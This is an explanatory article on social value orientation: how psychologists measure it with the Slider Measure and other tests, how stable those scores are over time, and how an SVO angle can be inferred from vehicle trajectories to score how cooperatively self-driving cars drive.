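# Social value orientation as a measure of how cooperatively self-driving vehicles behave in traffic

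## What is social value orientation, and why apply it to self-driving vehicles?

Social value orientation (SVO) is the weight a person gives to someone else's outcome relative to their own when a choice affects both. Psychologists have studied it since the late 1960s, usually by asking people to divide money with a stranger, and they express the result as an angle. Since 2019, engineers have calculated a similar angle from the way vehicles move, mostly to help self-driving cars anticipate human drivers. The same calculation could also score how cooperatively the self-driving cars themselves behave.

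A car is waiting at an intersection to turn left across the path of an oncoming car, with no green arrow. The oncoming driver can carry on at speed and leave the other car waiting, or slow down to open a gap and lose a little time and comfort. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) use this encounter in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* to introduce two quantities. The *reward to self* is what the choosing driver gets out of an action, in progress, comfort, safety and the like, and the *reward to other* is what the other driver gets out of the same action.

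With reward to self on the horizontal axis and reward to other on the vertical, every possible action becomes a point in a plane. Suppose, with invented numbers, that carrying on is worth 10 to the oncoming driver and 2 to the waiting one, while slowing down is worth 7 and 8. A driver who cares only about the horizontal axis carries on, and a driver who cares only about the vertical axis slows down. Most people fall somewhere between, and SVO gives their position as an angle φ, measured upwards from the horizontal axis. The driver then picks the action with the highest value of

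cos(φ) × reward to self + sin(φ) × reward to other.

At 0 degrees the other driver's reward has no weight, and at 45 degrees the two rewards count equally. Below 0 degrees the sine is negative, so the other driver's gain counts as a loss. In the invented example, slowing down lowers the oncoming driver's reward by 3 and raises the waiting driver's by 6. Slowing down therefore becomes the better choice once the tangent of the angle exceeds one half, at about 27 degrees.

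Psychologists usually name four idealised types along this scale. In *Reciprocity as an individual difference*, Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy (2013) used a single question to ask 148 people to choose one of four ways to split money with an anonymous partner. Each option was the best one for a different type.

| Type | Angle | Aim | Option (self / other) | Share choosing it | In the left-turn example |
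|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | near 90° | the most for the other | 50 / 100 | 5.4% | slows down |
| Prosocial | near 45° | the most for both together | 85 / 85 | 73.6% | slows down |
| Individualistic | near 0° | the most for oneself | 100 / 50 | 16.9% | carries on |
| Competitive | near −45° | the largest lead over the other | 85 / 15 | 4.1% | carries on |

The four options lie at exactly the four angles when measured from the point where both people receive 50. The prosocial share is fairly high. Drawing on several earlier studies, Schwarting and colleagues estimate that about half of people are prosocial and some 40 percent are individualistic. Choosing the popular option, 85 each, doesn't reveal a person's motive, because it is both the largest total on offer and the only equal split. A person who wants the largest total and a person who dislikes inequality would both choose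 it.

The types are reference points on a continuous scale. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, which introduced the now widely used SVO Slider Measure, describe the underlying quantity as how much a person will sacrifice to make someone else better or worse off. The scale continues past the four types to angles at which people would seek to harm themselves. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026), which uses SVO to represent differences among human drivers, mentions angles below −90 degrees as possibly pathological driving, while Schwarting and colleagues leave them out.

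### From choice experiments to traffic

Early game theory mostly assumed that players care only about their own payoffs. Experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, showed that many people do not play that way. But it was hard to infer motives from their choices, because a player who defects may be selfish, or may be well-meaning but expect the other to defect. In 1968 the psychologists David Messick and Charles McClintock avoided this problem with "decomposed games", in which one person alone decides what both will receive, so expectations about the other's behaviour no longer matter. Dawes (1980), in the review *Social Dilemmas*, cited their experiments as evidence that people take account of others' payoffs, but noted that some participants seemed to want the other person's payoff kept low.

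The angle dates from 1973, when Donald Griesinger and James Livingston plotted the possible outcomes on a circle, with a person's own outcomes on one axis and the other person's on the second. *Social Propensities* (2017) explains that the circular shape makes the maximum distance from the center the same in every direction. Orientations therefore differ only in their angle.

Wim Liebrand turned the circle into a test in 1984. His test, the ring measure, consists of 24 choices between pairs of outcomes. UBC Sauder's *Ring Measure of Social Values* gives a sample: $14.50 for me and a loss of $3.90 for the other, or $13.00 for me and a loss of $7.00 for the other. The second option is worse for both people, but a competitive person may choose it because it widens the gap between them from $18.40 to $20.00. Adding up the participant's chosen amounts, separately for self and for other, gives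 an arrow in the plane whose direction is the participant's SVO.

Liebrand, Wilke and colleagues (1986), in *Value Orientation and Conformity*, then tested whether such arrows were related to behaviour. They gave Dutch students 32 paired choices and told them they would never learn what the other person had chosen, so that strategy would not influence their answers. They could classify 126 of the 133 students as either cooperators or defectors. The students also played a game in groups of eight, where each could serve the group or themselves. Those classified as defectors chose the selfish option more often.

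Robotics took up the idea much later. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024) traces its arrival to the 2019 work of Schwarting and colleagues and describes its purpose as predicting human behaviour in traffic. Drivers in traffic don't answer a questionnaire, and their actions can depend on what they expect others to do, a complication that decomposed games had removed. For example, an oncoming driver who brakes may care about the waiting car or may simply expect it to pull out.

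What drivers know about each other matters too. Strictly, SVO describes how a person treats someone they know nothing about. Ackermann and colleagues cite a 1966 study in which people's orientations changed dramatically depending on whether the recipient was a friend, a stranger or an antagonist. Drivers are mostly strangers, but a driver who has just watched another car force its way into the lane now knows something about the person driving it.

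### Reading an angle from movement

The data available on the road are *trajectories*, the recorded positions and speeds of road users over time. A self-driving vehicle's trajectory is produced by its *driving policy*, the specific version of the software that decides how the vehicle moves. Thousands of cars may share a policy, though two cars of the same model may run different ones after an update.

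An angle can be estimated from a trajectory using *inverse optimal control*. Ordinary optimal control calculates the movement that best serves a given objective, such as arriving quickly without hard braking. The inverse method infers the objective from the movement, assuming that the agent acts nearly optimally. Machine learning researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. In the left-turn case, the analyst predicts how drivers with different angles would have approached the intersection and selects the angle whose predicted path is closest to the real one, called the *fitted angle*. The method can allow for some driver error. For example, *A Cooperative Optimal Control Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2022) estimates a human driver's angle with a model in which better trajectories are exponentially more likely, but never certain.

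The fitted angle depends on the rewards used to calculate it. With the invented numbers above, an oncoming driver who slows down must have an angle above roughly 27 degrees. If slowing down actually reduces that driver's reward by 6 instead of 3, perhaps because a truck is close behind, the threshold rises to 45 degrees, so the same manoeuvre implies a more generous driver. Experimenters set the payoffs in money in the laboratory, but analysts studying road traffic have to assume the rewards or learn them from other driving data.

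*SocialDriveGen* (2025), a method for generating simulated traffic, raises two similar objections. First, drivers usually cannot see where another car is going, so they can realistically care only about things they can infer, such as its safety and comfort. Second, a single angle cannot distinguish selfish drivers, who care a lot about themselves and little about others, from reckless drivers, who care little about either. The second objection follows from the formula, because the squares of the cosine and the sine always add up to one, so no angle can express low concern for both parties. This is a bigger problem when the angle is used to score driving than when it is used to forecast it, since the difference between selfish and reckless driving matters considerably to someone standing at a crossing.

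### Why giving way is a social dilemma

In Dawes's strict definition, a *social dilemma* is a situation in which each individual does better by defecting (not cooperating) whatever the others do, yet everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect. A single left turn is not a social dilemma, because only the oncoming driver can cooperate, by slowing down. Many turns taken together are one, because each driver is sometimes waiting to turn and sometimes approaching. With the invented numbers, a driver who meets each situation once collects 12 if nobody ever slows down and 15 if everybody does, but any one driver still gains 3 by not slowing down. Schwarting and colleagues make the same point about congestion and describe driving as a sequence of social dilemmas.

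When two cars approach a stretch where the road narrows to one lane, each driver would like to go first, but both do worst if neither gives way. Game theorists call this pattern Chicken. It fails Dawes's test because the best move depends on what the other driver does, but Liebrand and colleagues use a broader definition that includes it. In Chicken, even a wholly selfish driver gives way once it is clear that the other car will not stop, so giving way there is weaker evidence of a high angle than giving way at the left turn.

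### Predicting a driver and scoring a vehicle

Engineers mostly use the fitted angle for prediction. A self-driving car estimates another driver's angle from the oncoming vehicle's trajectory, predicts whether that driver will brake, and plans its turn accordingly. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a review, describes this approach. In related work, developers choose an angle for the self-driving car itself instead of inferring one. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) builds an angle between 0 and 90 degrees into the vehicle's own objective, so that it will yield to a pedestrian when necessary to avoid danger.

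In scoring, an outside observer records how a deployed self-driving vehicle treats other road users and calculates an angle meant to measure how cooperative it is. Few studies attempt this. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) comes fairly close, calculating an angle for each party at each moment from the motion of both. Its measure of a party's reward to itself includes how far that party's speed departs from the human average, so it is unclear whether a vehicle that is merely slow would be scored as considerate.

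Prediction and scoring are easy to confuse because they can use the same arithmetic, but they have different requirements. Suppose the oncoming driver brakes for a plastic bag on the road. A fitted angle of 60 degrees may predict the braking well enough for the waiting car to turn safely, but it describes the driver wrongly, because the driver wasn't braking to help that car. This error hardly matters for prediction, and the estimate can also change from one second to the next as long as the forecasts stay good. A score has to be sound as a measurement, which psychologists judge by two standards.

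*Reliability* is the consistency of a measurement. Its most familiar form is test-retest reliability, which is how closely individuals' scores on one occasion match their scores on a later one. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the property it is meant to measure. Researchers assess it indirectly, for instance by checking whether two tests of the same property agree, or whether the score correlates with the behaviour it should, as in the Dutch group games. A measure can be reliable without being valid. A policy that brakes early for every object, even a plastic bag, might consistently get a high angle without giving any weight to other people's outcomes. A similar problem arises with human drivers, since Dawes counts social norms and conscience alongside altruism as reasons to cooperate, and a driver may give way out of habit or respect for the rules.

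The case for scoring vehicles anyway is that there are many of them and the usual statistics record little about how considerately they drive. DiMauro (2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*) reported in October that Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet, had about 4,000 vehicles and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. It already operates in 15 US cities and has announced services in London, Tokyo, Singapore and Canada (Collins, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*). An inconsiderate human driver bothers only the people nearby, but if a widely installed driving policy tends not to open gaps for other drivers, every car running that version behaves the same way. Crash rates might not reveal this, because a car can go years without letting anyone merge and still not hit anyone. Trajectories might, and observers can record them from the roadside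 without access to the company's software.

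## How is the angle measured in people, and how reliable is it?

Psychologists mostly measure SVO with one of two short tests. The SVO Slider Measure produces an angle in degrees, while the older triple-dominance measure only sorts people into types. The slider angle is the natural benchmark for a vehicle's fitted angle, because both express the weight placed on one's own reward relative to someone else's. Researchers have also measured the slider angle repeatedly in the same people, at intervals from an hour to four years.

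### Six lines and one angle

Murphy and colleagues built the Slider Measure from the four idealised types. Each type's point in the plane is the split that represented it in the four-option question above, such as 85 each for the prosocial type. Six straight lines connect the four points, and each line is a primary item. Participants mark the split they like best on each line. The paper version has nine splits per line, including the two ends.

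The items differ in how much participants must give up to benefit the other person. On item 5, every point they give up goes to the other person. On item 6, they can give up 15 points to give the other person 35 more, while on item 3 they would have to give up 35 to give the other person 15 more. On items 1 and 2, they can choose the best split for the other person without giving up any points.

The points can stand for real money. In the study that introduced the measure, 56 people at a European university made their choices on paper. After each session, the experimenters picked four participants at random and paid out one of each person's decisions at 50 Swiss cents per point. The winners received 81.70 francs on average, so participants had a reason to choose what they actually preferred.

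The table follows an invented respondent through the six items, next to a pure individualist.

| Item | One end (self / other) | Other end (self / other) | Respondent | Pure individualist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 15 | 85 / 85 | any point on the line |
| 2 | 85 / 15 | 100 / 50 | 100 / 50 | 100 / 50 |
| 3 | 50 / 100 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 85 |
| 4 | 50 / 100 | 85 / 15 | 68 / 58 | 85 / 15 |
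| 5 | 100 / 50 | 50 / 100 | 88 / 63 | 100 / 50 |
| 6 | 100 / 50 | 85 / 85 | 91 / 72 | 100 / 50 |
| Mean | | | 86.2 / 68.8 | 92.5 / 44.2 to 55.8 |

The respondent is generous where it is free, on items 1 and 2, and refuses the bad bargain on item 3. On the last three items they give up part of what they could have had. The slider angle comes from the two means:

slider angle = arctan((mean to other − 50) / (mean to self − 50)).

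Subtracting 50 puts the origin at the centre of the circle on which the four types lie. For this respondent the formula gives arctan(18.8 / 36.2), or 27.5 degrees.

A pure individualist can score anywhere from −7.82 to 7.82 degrees. On item 1, their own payoff is 85 wherever they put the mark, so they have no selfish reason to prefer one position over another. The slider angle is −7.82 degrees if they give the other person 15 and 7.82 degrees if they give 85. In practice, people who are otherwise selfish tend to give 85, and the most common score in the sample was exactly 7.82 degrees.

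A similar gap affects people who want the largest total for both. Item 5 always adds up to 150, so they are indifferent along the whole line and can score anywhere from 37.09 to 52.91 degrees. A perfect altruist scores 61.39 degrees and a perfect competitor −16.26, far from the 90 and −45 degrees of the idealised types, because the six lines cover only part of the circle. Murphy and colleagues set the boundaries between the categories halfway between neighbouring types:

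| Category | Slider angle |
|---|---|
| Altruistic | above 57.15° |
| Prosocial | 22.45° to 57.15° |
| Individualistic | −12.04° to 22.45° |
| Competitive | below −12.04° |

The respondent at 27.5 degrees therefore barely counts as prosocial. Moving their mark on item 4 two places along, to 76 / 36, would have lowered their angle to 22.0 degrees and classified them as an individualist. Murphy and colleagues advise using the categories only for comparison with older studies.

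### The slider angle and the angle in the formula

The slider angle differs from φ, the angle that weights the two rewards in the engineers' formula. A person who followed that formula exactly would have no reason to prefer the middle of a line, because along a straight line a weighted sum of the two payoffs either rises steadily towards one end or stays constant.

On item 6, for example, such a person gives up 15 points to give the other person 35 whenever tan(φ) is above 15/35, or φ is above about 23 degrees. The same calculation for all six items gives a slider angle of 7.8 degrees for everyone with a φ between 0 and about 22 degrees, and 37.1 degrees for everyone between about 23 and 45. Driver models with φ set to 10 and 20 degrees would therefore get the same score on the Slider Measure, even though they would behave differently at some intersections.

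Real people do stop in the middle of the slider. They may care about equality as well as totals, or mind each further sacrifice more than the last. Whatever the reason, the straight-line formula does not describe them, so an engineer who copied a slider angle of 27.5 degrees into a driver model would be mixing two scales. The problem is worse below zero, because a perfect competitor scores only −16.26 degrees on the test, which leaves no human score to compare with a vehicle's fitted angle of −45 degrees.

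### Joint gain or equality

The six primary items hardly distinguish people who want the largest total from people who want an equal division. A person who always picks the most equal split scores 37.48 degrees, which is within the range for someone who always picks the largest total.

Murphy and colleagues added nine optional secondary items to separate the wish for the largest joint gain from the dislike of inequality. On each item, the line crosses the point where both people receive the same amount, while the largest total is elsewhere or the total is constant. One line runs from 50 / 100 to 100 / 90. A person who wants the largest total chooses 100 / 90, which gives the pair 190 points. A person who dislikes inequality chooses 94 / 91, where the gap is 3 points instead of 10, although the pair receives 5 points fewer. An index from 0 (pure equality) to 1 (pure joint gain) summarises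 the answers. The 79 people who had answered prosocially throughout divided roughly evenly between the two halves of the scale. The largest group, 29 percent, always chose joint gain.

The two motives would lead to different driving. At a merge, the most equal outcome might be for both cars to lose four seconds, while the most efficient might be for only one car to lose five. Two drivers with the same slider angle could therefore disagree about which outcome is more considerate.

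### The ring and triple-dominance measures

Liebrand's ring measure covers the whole circle, unlike the Slider Measure, but people answer it less consistently. Murphy and colleagues gave both tests to the same people and checked whether their answers were consistent. Someone who prefers the prosocial point to the individualistic one, and the individualistic one to the competitive one, should also prefer the prosocial point to the competitive one. On the Slider Measure, 98 percent passed this check, while only 55 percent gave internally consistent answers on the ring measure.

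The triple-dominance measure is simpler and classifies people as prosocial, individualistic or competitive. *Development of Prosocial, Individualistic, and Competitive Orientations* (Van Lange, De Bruin and colleagues, 1997) defines prosocials as people who tend both to raise joint outcomes and to reduce differences in outcomes, so the test doesn't separate those motives. It has nine items with three options each. One item, for example, offers 480 points for each person, 540 for oneself and 280 for the other, or 480 for oneself and 80 for the other. To be classified, a person must make at least six choices that match the same type. Someone who makes five prosocial and four individualistic choices therefore remains unclassified, even though they may have a real mixed preference.

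The two popular tests often disagree. *Wherefore Art Thou Competitors?* (Liu, Stivers and colleagues, 2024) compared them in 8,021 people, mostly students, from 31 countries and regions. The tests gave the same type for 69.6 percent of the people whom the triple-dominance measure could classify. This is a kappa of 0.46, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

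About a third of the disagreement came from competitors. The triple-dominance measure classified 13.7 percent of participants as competitors, and the Slider Measure 2.7 percent. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the Slider Measure's items, because only items 1 and 2 let a competitor choose differently from an individualist. On the other four, the option that gives the most to oneself also gives the largest lead over the other person, so most competitors are classified as individualists. The Slider Measure is therefore better suited to measuring how much people are willing to give than to identifying competitors.

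### From one week to six months

To check test-retest reliability, Murphy and colleagues tested their participants in three weekly sessions. The correlation between a person's slider angles one week apart was 0.915, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. For the ring measure it was 0.599, but those sessions were two weeks apart, which slightly favours the Slider Measure in this comparison. The triple-dominance measure doesn't produce an angle, so the researchers used Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, a statistic for categories, which was 0.391 over one week.

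The tests are easier to compare by the share of people who stayed in the same category, which was 89 percent for the Slider Measure, 70 percent for triple dominance and 68 percent for the ring. The slider angle correlated about as well with the ring angle (0.65 on average) as the ring angle did with itself on retest. This is good evidence that the two tests measure the same thing and that the ring measures it with more noise.

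The figure of 0.915 comes from 46 people, and later studies found lower correlations. *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure* (de Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra, 2022) collected the earlier results. One study found 0.79 over a week among 872 people. Another, with 124 people, found only 0.72 over about an hour. In a study of Argentine students, the one-week correlation was 0.75 among those who received only a show-up fee, but 0.35 among 62 students whose choices affected their pay. That last result would be a problem if it held up, because real payment is supposed to make the answers more trustworthy. But the group was small, and much larger paid samples have been far more stable.

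*Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives* (Bakker and Dijkstra, 2021) found that the Slider Measure was the most reliable of the three tests over three months in a sample of 88 students. About 78 percent of the students stayed in the same category. Later papers disagree about the correlation, with some giving 0.698, but de Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra themselves give 0.60.

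The Dutch study by de Matos Fernandes and colleagues is more informative because it used a representative panel and measured more often. It began with 495 people and repeated the six items every month from January to June 2021. The points were hypothetical. The correlation between months was lowest between the first and the last, at 0.66. Among the 230 people who completed all six waves, the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people, was 0.78. About a fifth of the variation was therefore within people.

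Those figures exclude about 14 percent of the answer sets, which the researchers judged inconsistent. Even so, the average person's angle moved by about 5 degrees between the first two months. On average, 12 percent of people changed category from one month to the next, and people near the boundary of 22.45 degrees were the most likely to change. This fits the worked example, in which a slightly different answer on a single item was enough to move the respondent across the boundary.

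### Four years of repeated measurement

The longest record comes from Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025), in *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure*. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and tested them six times between November 2015 and December 2019, first at the start and then one week, half a year, one year, two years and four years later. Of the 1,009 people who started, 397 took part in the last wave. The chance of dropping out did not depend on the slider angle. The choices were for small amounts of real money. 100 points were worth 50 cents, and one randomly selected decision was paid out.

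The mean angle over all 3,957 measurements was 23.86 degrees, with a standard deviation of 13.96. Few people scored near the mean. Scores clustered near 10 and 35 degrees, roughly where consistent individualists and consistent prosocials fall. Hardly anyone was competitive, and only one participant was altruistic, in a single wave.

Frei and colleagues measured stability with rank-order correlations, which compare people's ranks in the sample rather than their exact scores. The table lists their results alongside those from the shorter studies.

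| Interval | People | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 46 | 0.915 | Murphy and colleagues |
| 1 week | 820 | 0.79 | Frei and colleagues |
| 1 month | 495 at the start | 0.75 to 0.84 | de Matos Fernandes and colleagues |
| 3 months | 88 | 0.60 or 0.70 | Bakker and Dijkstra |
| 5 months | 495 at the start | 0.66 | de Matos Fernandes and colleagues |
| 6 months | 618 | 0.67 | Frei and colleagues |
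| 1 year | 662 | 0.66 | Frei and colleagues |
| 2 years | 451 | 0.64 | Frei and colleagues |
| 4 years | 397 | 0.58 | Frei and colleagues |

The correlation between people's first and repeat test results is 0.79 after a week and 0.58 after four years. Much of the first week's drop below 1 must be noise, since few people change their outlook in a week. Dividing the four-year figure by the one-week figure roughly corrects for that noise and gives a stability of about 0.73 for the underlying orientation.

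The first measurement also seems to be the noisiest. The first and fifth waves, two years apart, correlated at 0.64, while the fifth and sixth, also two years apart, correlated at 0.78. In the Dutch panel, month-to-month correlations also rose, from 0.75 to 0.84. People may get used to the task, or careless participants may drop out. Either way, correlations with the first test understate how stable people are.

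The average angle fell by only about 0.6 degrees a year, and Frei and colleagues suggest that events outside the study or growing familiarity with the task might explain the decline. Women scored about 2.5 degrees higher than men. Older people scored higher, by about one degree per decade of age, and changed less between waves. Between 14 and 22 percent of people changed category between any two waves. These changes took place over weeks or years, whereas engineers often let a driver's fitted angle change within seconds.

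### Whether people give, and how much

Frei and colleagues also calculated the stability of each item separately. Four items mainly measure whether people consider the other person's benefit at all. Their rank-order correlations were between 0.43 and 0.57 over two years and between 0.45 and 0.55 over four. The other two items measure degree, and their correlations were lower. Item 3, which offers a choice between prosocial and altruistic splits, had correlations of 0.38 over two years and 0.24 over four. Item 2, which offers a choice between individualistic and competitive splits, had correlations of 0.26 and 0.31. Frei and colleagues conclude that people have a stable tendency to consider others or not, while how far they go depends more on the situation.

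Part of that difference may come from the items. On item 2, almost everyone makes the same choice. In the Dutch panel, the average participant kept 99.5 of a possible 100 points, with a standard deviation of less than 2 in most waves. When people differ so little, a few response errors are enough to change their ranking and make the correlation low, even if nobody has really changed. Item 3 has the same problem to a lesser degree. An appendix to the study by Frei and colleagues is consistent with this, since people's answers on item 3 did not move further apart as the interval grew, unlike on nearly all the other items. The evidence that the decision to consider others is stable is therefore stronger than the evidence that the amount of consideration is unstable.

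The whole test was more stable than any single item, with a two-year figure of 0.64. Averaging over six different trade-offs cancels some of the noise in each. A score for a driver, human or not, should likewise be less stable if it is based on a single encounter than if it is averaged over several.

### Comparison with games and personality scales

The same participants also played two standard economic games. In the dictator game, one player divides 100 points with another who has no say. In Frei and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players received 60 points if both cooperated and 20 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 100 and the cooperator received nothing. The participants also filled in a ten-question version of the Big Five, a widely used set of personality scales, and reported how often they had done various good deeds in the past year.

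| Measure | About 2 years | About 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Big Five short form, five scales | 0.76 to 0.87 | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| Self-reported good deeds | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Slider angle | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Dictator game | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.33 | 0.29 |

The Big Five questions were first asked in the third wave, so their intervals were half a year shorter than those for the other measures. An earlier study of the full Big Five may be a fairer comparison. Its correlations over four years ranged from 0.64 for conscientiousness to 0.74 for extraversion, with 0.68 for agreeableness, the scale closest in meaning to SVO. The slider angle is therefore somewhat less stable than an ordinary personality trait but clearly more stable than behaviour in a single game.

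The two games have only one decision each, so they cannot average out noise. A choice in the prisoner's dilemma also depends on what the player expects the partner to do, and that expectation can change even when the player's concern for others does not. Personality scales have an advantage here because they rely on self-descriptions, which may change less than the way people divide money.

Researchers interpret similar numbers differently. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues think their results support calling SVO a personality trait. Frei and colleagues prefer to describe the slider angle as a specific behavioural tendency, one expression of a broader trait such as agreeableness. The second description fits the four-year data better, because the test covers only one kind of behaviour and its scores are less stable than those on most trait scales.

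### What happens to random answers

Some people click through a survey without reading it. Ideally, a test would flag their answers, or at least spread them evenly over the categories. Bakker and Dijkstra found that the Slider Measure classifies the vast majority of random answers as prosocial or individualistic and very few as altruistic or competitive.

The geometry of the six items accounts for this. A person who leaves every slider in the middle gives themselves 80 points on average and the other person 62.5, for an angle of 22.6 degrees, almost exactly on the boundary between individualistic and prosocial. Random answers scatter around the same point, with a mean of about 23 degrees and a standard deviation of about 13 if each of the nine printed splits is equally likely. A person has to choose near the same extreme on almost every item to end up in the altruistic or competitive category,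 which rarely happens by chance.

Those numbers are close to the mean of 23.86 and standard deviation of 13.96 that Frei and colleagues measured in real people. A sample's average slider angle therefore does not show that the participants understood the task. The shape of the distribution is better evidence, because random answers would form a single peak around 23 degrees instead of one on each side of it. The retest correlations are stronger evidence still, because random answers on two occasions would not correlate.

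Researchers can screen out careless answers in two ways. One is to check that a person's preferences fit together. In the Dutch panel, 9 percent of the answer sets failed this check, as did 10 percent of participants in the international sample. Bakker and Dijkstra proposed the other, which uses the length of the arrow from the centre point (50, 50) to the person's mean payoffs. Consistent answers make the arrow longer because they point in the same direction. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues rejected arrows shorter than 35. The person who leaves every slider in the middle has an arrow of 32.5 and fails, while the respondent in the worked example has one of 40.8 and passes.

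Stricter screening makes the test look more reliable. With a minimum length of 40, the intraclass correlation in the Dutch panel rose from 0.78 to 0.90, but this meant discarding 36 percent of the answer sets. Some of those answers probably came from people with mixed but sincere preferences, so the correlation rose partly because these people were excluded.

### How well the score predicts cooperation

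A stable score is useful only if it relates to how people behave. Murphy and colleagues had 100 other people take the Slider Measure and then play a single anonymous prisoner's dilemma for money. The correlation between the slider angle and cooperation was 0.239, so the angle accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in choices. If half of all players cooperate, a correlation of this size means that roughly 60 percent of the higher-scoring half cooperate, compared with 40 percent of the lower-scoring half. Murphy and colleagues say the correlation is similar in size to those in other paid experiments, citing a 2009 meta-analysis of SVO and cooperation by Daniel Balliet, Craig Parks and Jeff Joireman.

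The correlation of 0.24 is low partly because a single choice is hard to predict with any test. Noise in two measures limits their correlation to roughly the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Frei and colleagues' two-year reliabilities were 0.64 for the slider angle and 0.33 for the prisoner's dilemma, which gives a maximum of about 0.46. The observed correlation is about half of that.

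People's expectations of each other probably explain some of the rest. A 2018 meta-analysis by Jan Luca Pletzer and colleagues examined how SVO relates to expectations of cooperation. Liu and colleagues cite it as evidence that the slider and triple-dominance measures lead to much the same conclusions about that relationship. They also report that a 2020 meta-analysis found that SVO predicts behaviour better in games where one player can gain at the other's expense. The left turn across oncoming traffic is such a situation.

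The evidence from outside the laboratory is more limited. In the international sample, Liu and colleagues compared SVO with social mindfulness, measured by whether people left the only item of its kind for the next person, such as the one orange baseball cap. Competitors did this less often than individualists and prosocials, and were also less trusting. However, an analysis of the first two waves of the American panel found only weak correlations between the slider angle and the good deeds that participants reported. The 14 deeds included giving money to a homeless person, offering a seat on a bus and letting a stranger go ahead in line, which is the closest of the 14 to what happens at a merge.

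## How is an angle inferred from a vehicle's trajectory?

To fit an angle to a trajectory, an analyst needs values for the drivers' rewards and a model of how each driver responds to the other. Two studies present ways to obtain both. The 2019 study by Schwarting and colleagues weighs a driver's own reward against the other driver's, and a 2023 study from Shanghai weighs an individual reward against a shared one.

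### What one yield reveals

Suppose that slowing down for a waiting car costs an oncoming driver 3 units of reward and gives the waiting driver 4, while carrying on changes nothing for either of them. A driver who follows the formula slows down only if

4 × sin(φ) > 3 × cos(φ).

The driver's angle must therefore exceed arctan(3/4), or about 36.9 degrees. A single yield gives only this lower bound, since drivers at 40 and 85 degrees would both yield. If the driver does not yield, 36.9 degrees is an upper bound instead.

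More encounters narrow the range if their stakes differ. If the same driver later refuses to slow down when they would lose 4 and the other driver would gain 3, the angle must be below arctan(4/3), or about 53.1 degrees. Repeating the first encounter would not narrow the range, because the threshold would be the same. The six items of the Slider Measure have different exchange rates for the same reason.

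The bound also depends on what the oncoming driver expects. The waiting driver gains 4 units only by taking the gap. If the oncoming driver thinks there is an even chance of that, the expected gain is 2 and the bound rises to arctan(3/2), or about 56.3 degrees. An analyst who doesn't know what the oncoming driver expected can't tell which bound applies.

A full trajectory contains more information than a yes-or-no decision because drivers also choose how much to slow down. Suppose that slowing by *s* metres per second costs the driver *s*² units and gives the other driver 4*s* units. The cost is squared because hard braking is disproportionately unpleasant. The best choice for a driver with angle φ is then *s* = 2 × tan(φ). A driver who slows by 1 metre per second has an angle of 26.6 degrees, and one who slows by 2 has an angle of 45. Each amount of braking corresponds to exactly one angle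 only because the example fixes the cost of braking.

### Rewards and best responses

Schwarting and colleagues first use inverse reinforcement learning to infer drivers' reward functions, which give a driver's reward at each moment based on features such as delay, comfort, distance to other cars and progress towards the goal. They learn these functions from recordings of US Highway 101 in NGSIM, a public collection of vehicle trajectories from the US Federal Highway Administration. They then solve a second inverse problem to estimate how much a particular driver cares about other drivers' rewards.

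Each driver in the model then plans a sequence of accelerations and steering movements that maximises the weighted sum of the two rewards over a short period. Since both rewards depend on where the other car goes, each driver's best plan depends on the other driver's plan.

One solution is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader decides first and a follower reacts. This suits a four-way stop, where the first car to arrive goes first. At a merge it is often unclear who leads, so Schwarting and colleagues model both drivers as choosing at once. The second driver picks the best response to the first, the first readjusts, and so on until they reach a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of plans where neither driver can do better by changing only their own.

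Assuming an equilibrium also specifies what each driver expects, because at an equilibrium each driver correctly anticipates what the other will do. The method does not measure whether real drivers do this. If a driver brakes because they misjudged the other car's intentions, the model has to account for the braking through the angle, the only quantity it can adjust for each driver.

Updating each driver's plan in turn can take too many rounds for a car that needs an answer immediately. Schwarting and colleagues avoid this by using the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that a best plan has to satisfy. These extend the rule that the ground is level at the top of a hill to cases where a fence stops the climber before the top. The fences here are limits such as a safe distance between cars. A solver then searches for plans that satisfy all the drivers' conditions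 at once. The solution is only locally optimal, so another equilibrium may exist in which the cars pass in the opposite order.

### Weighing the candidate angles

The analyst repeats this calculation for a range of candidate angles. Each candidate produces a predicted trajectory, and the candidates whose predictions lie closest to the recorded trajectory receive the most weight. Schwarting and colleagues calculate the weight with a Gaussian kernel, which has the form

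weight = exp(−*d*² / 2σ²),

where *d* is the distance between the predicted and recorded trajectories and σ determines how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. The table shows an invented example with three candidates and σ set to 1 metre.

| Candidate angle | Distance from the recording | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.0 m | 0.14 | 10% |
| 45° | 0.5 m | 0.88 | 66% |
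| 90° | 1.5 m | 0.32 | 24% |

The most likely candidate is 45 degrees, while the average weighted by the shares is about 51 degrees. The spread of the shares shows how uncertain the estimate is. If all three distances were about the same, the recording would provide little information about the angle.

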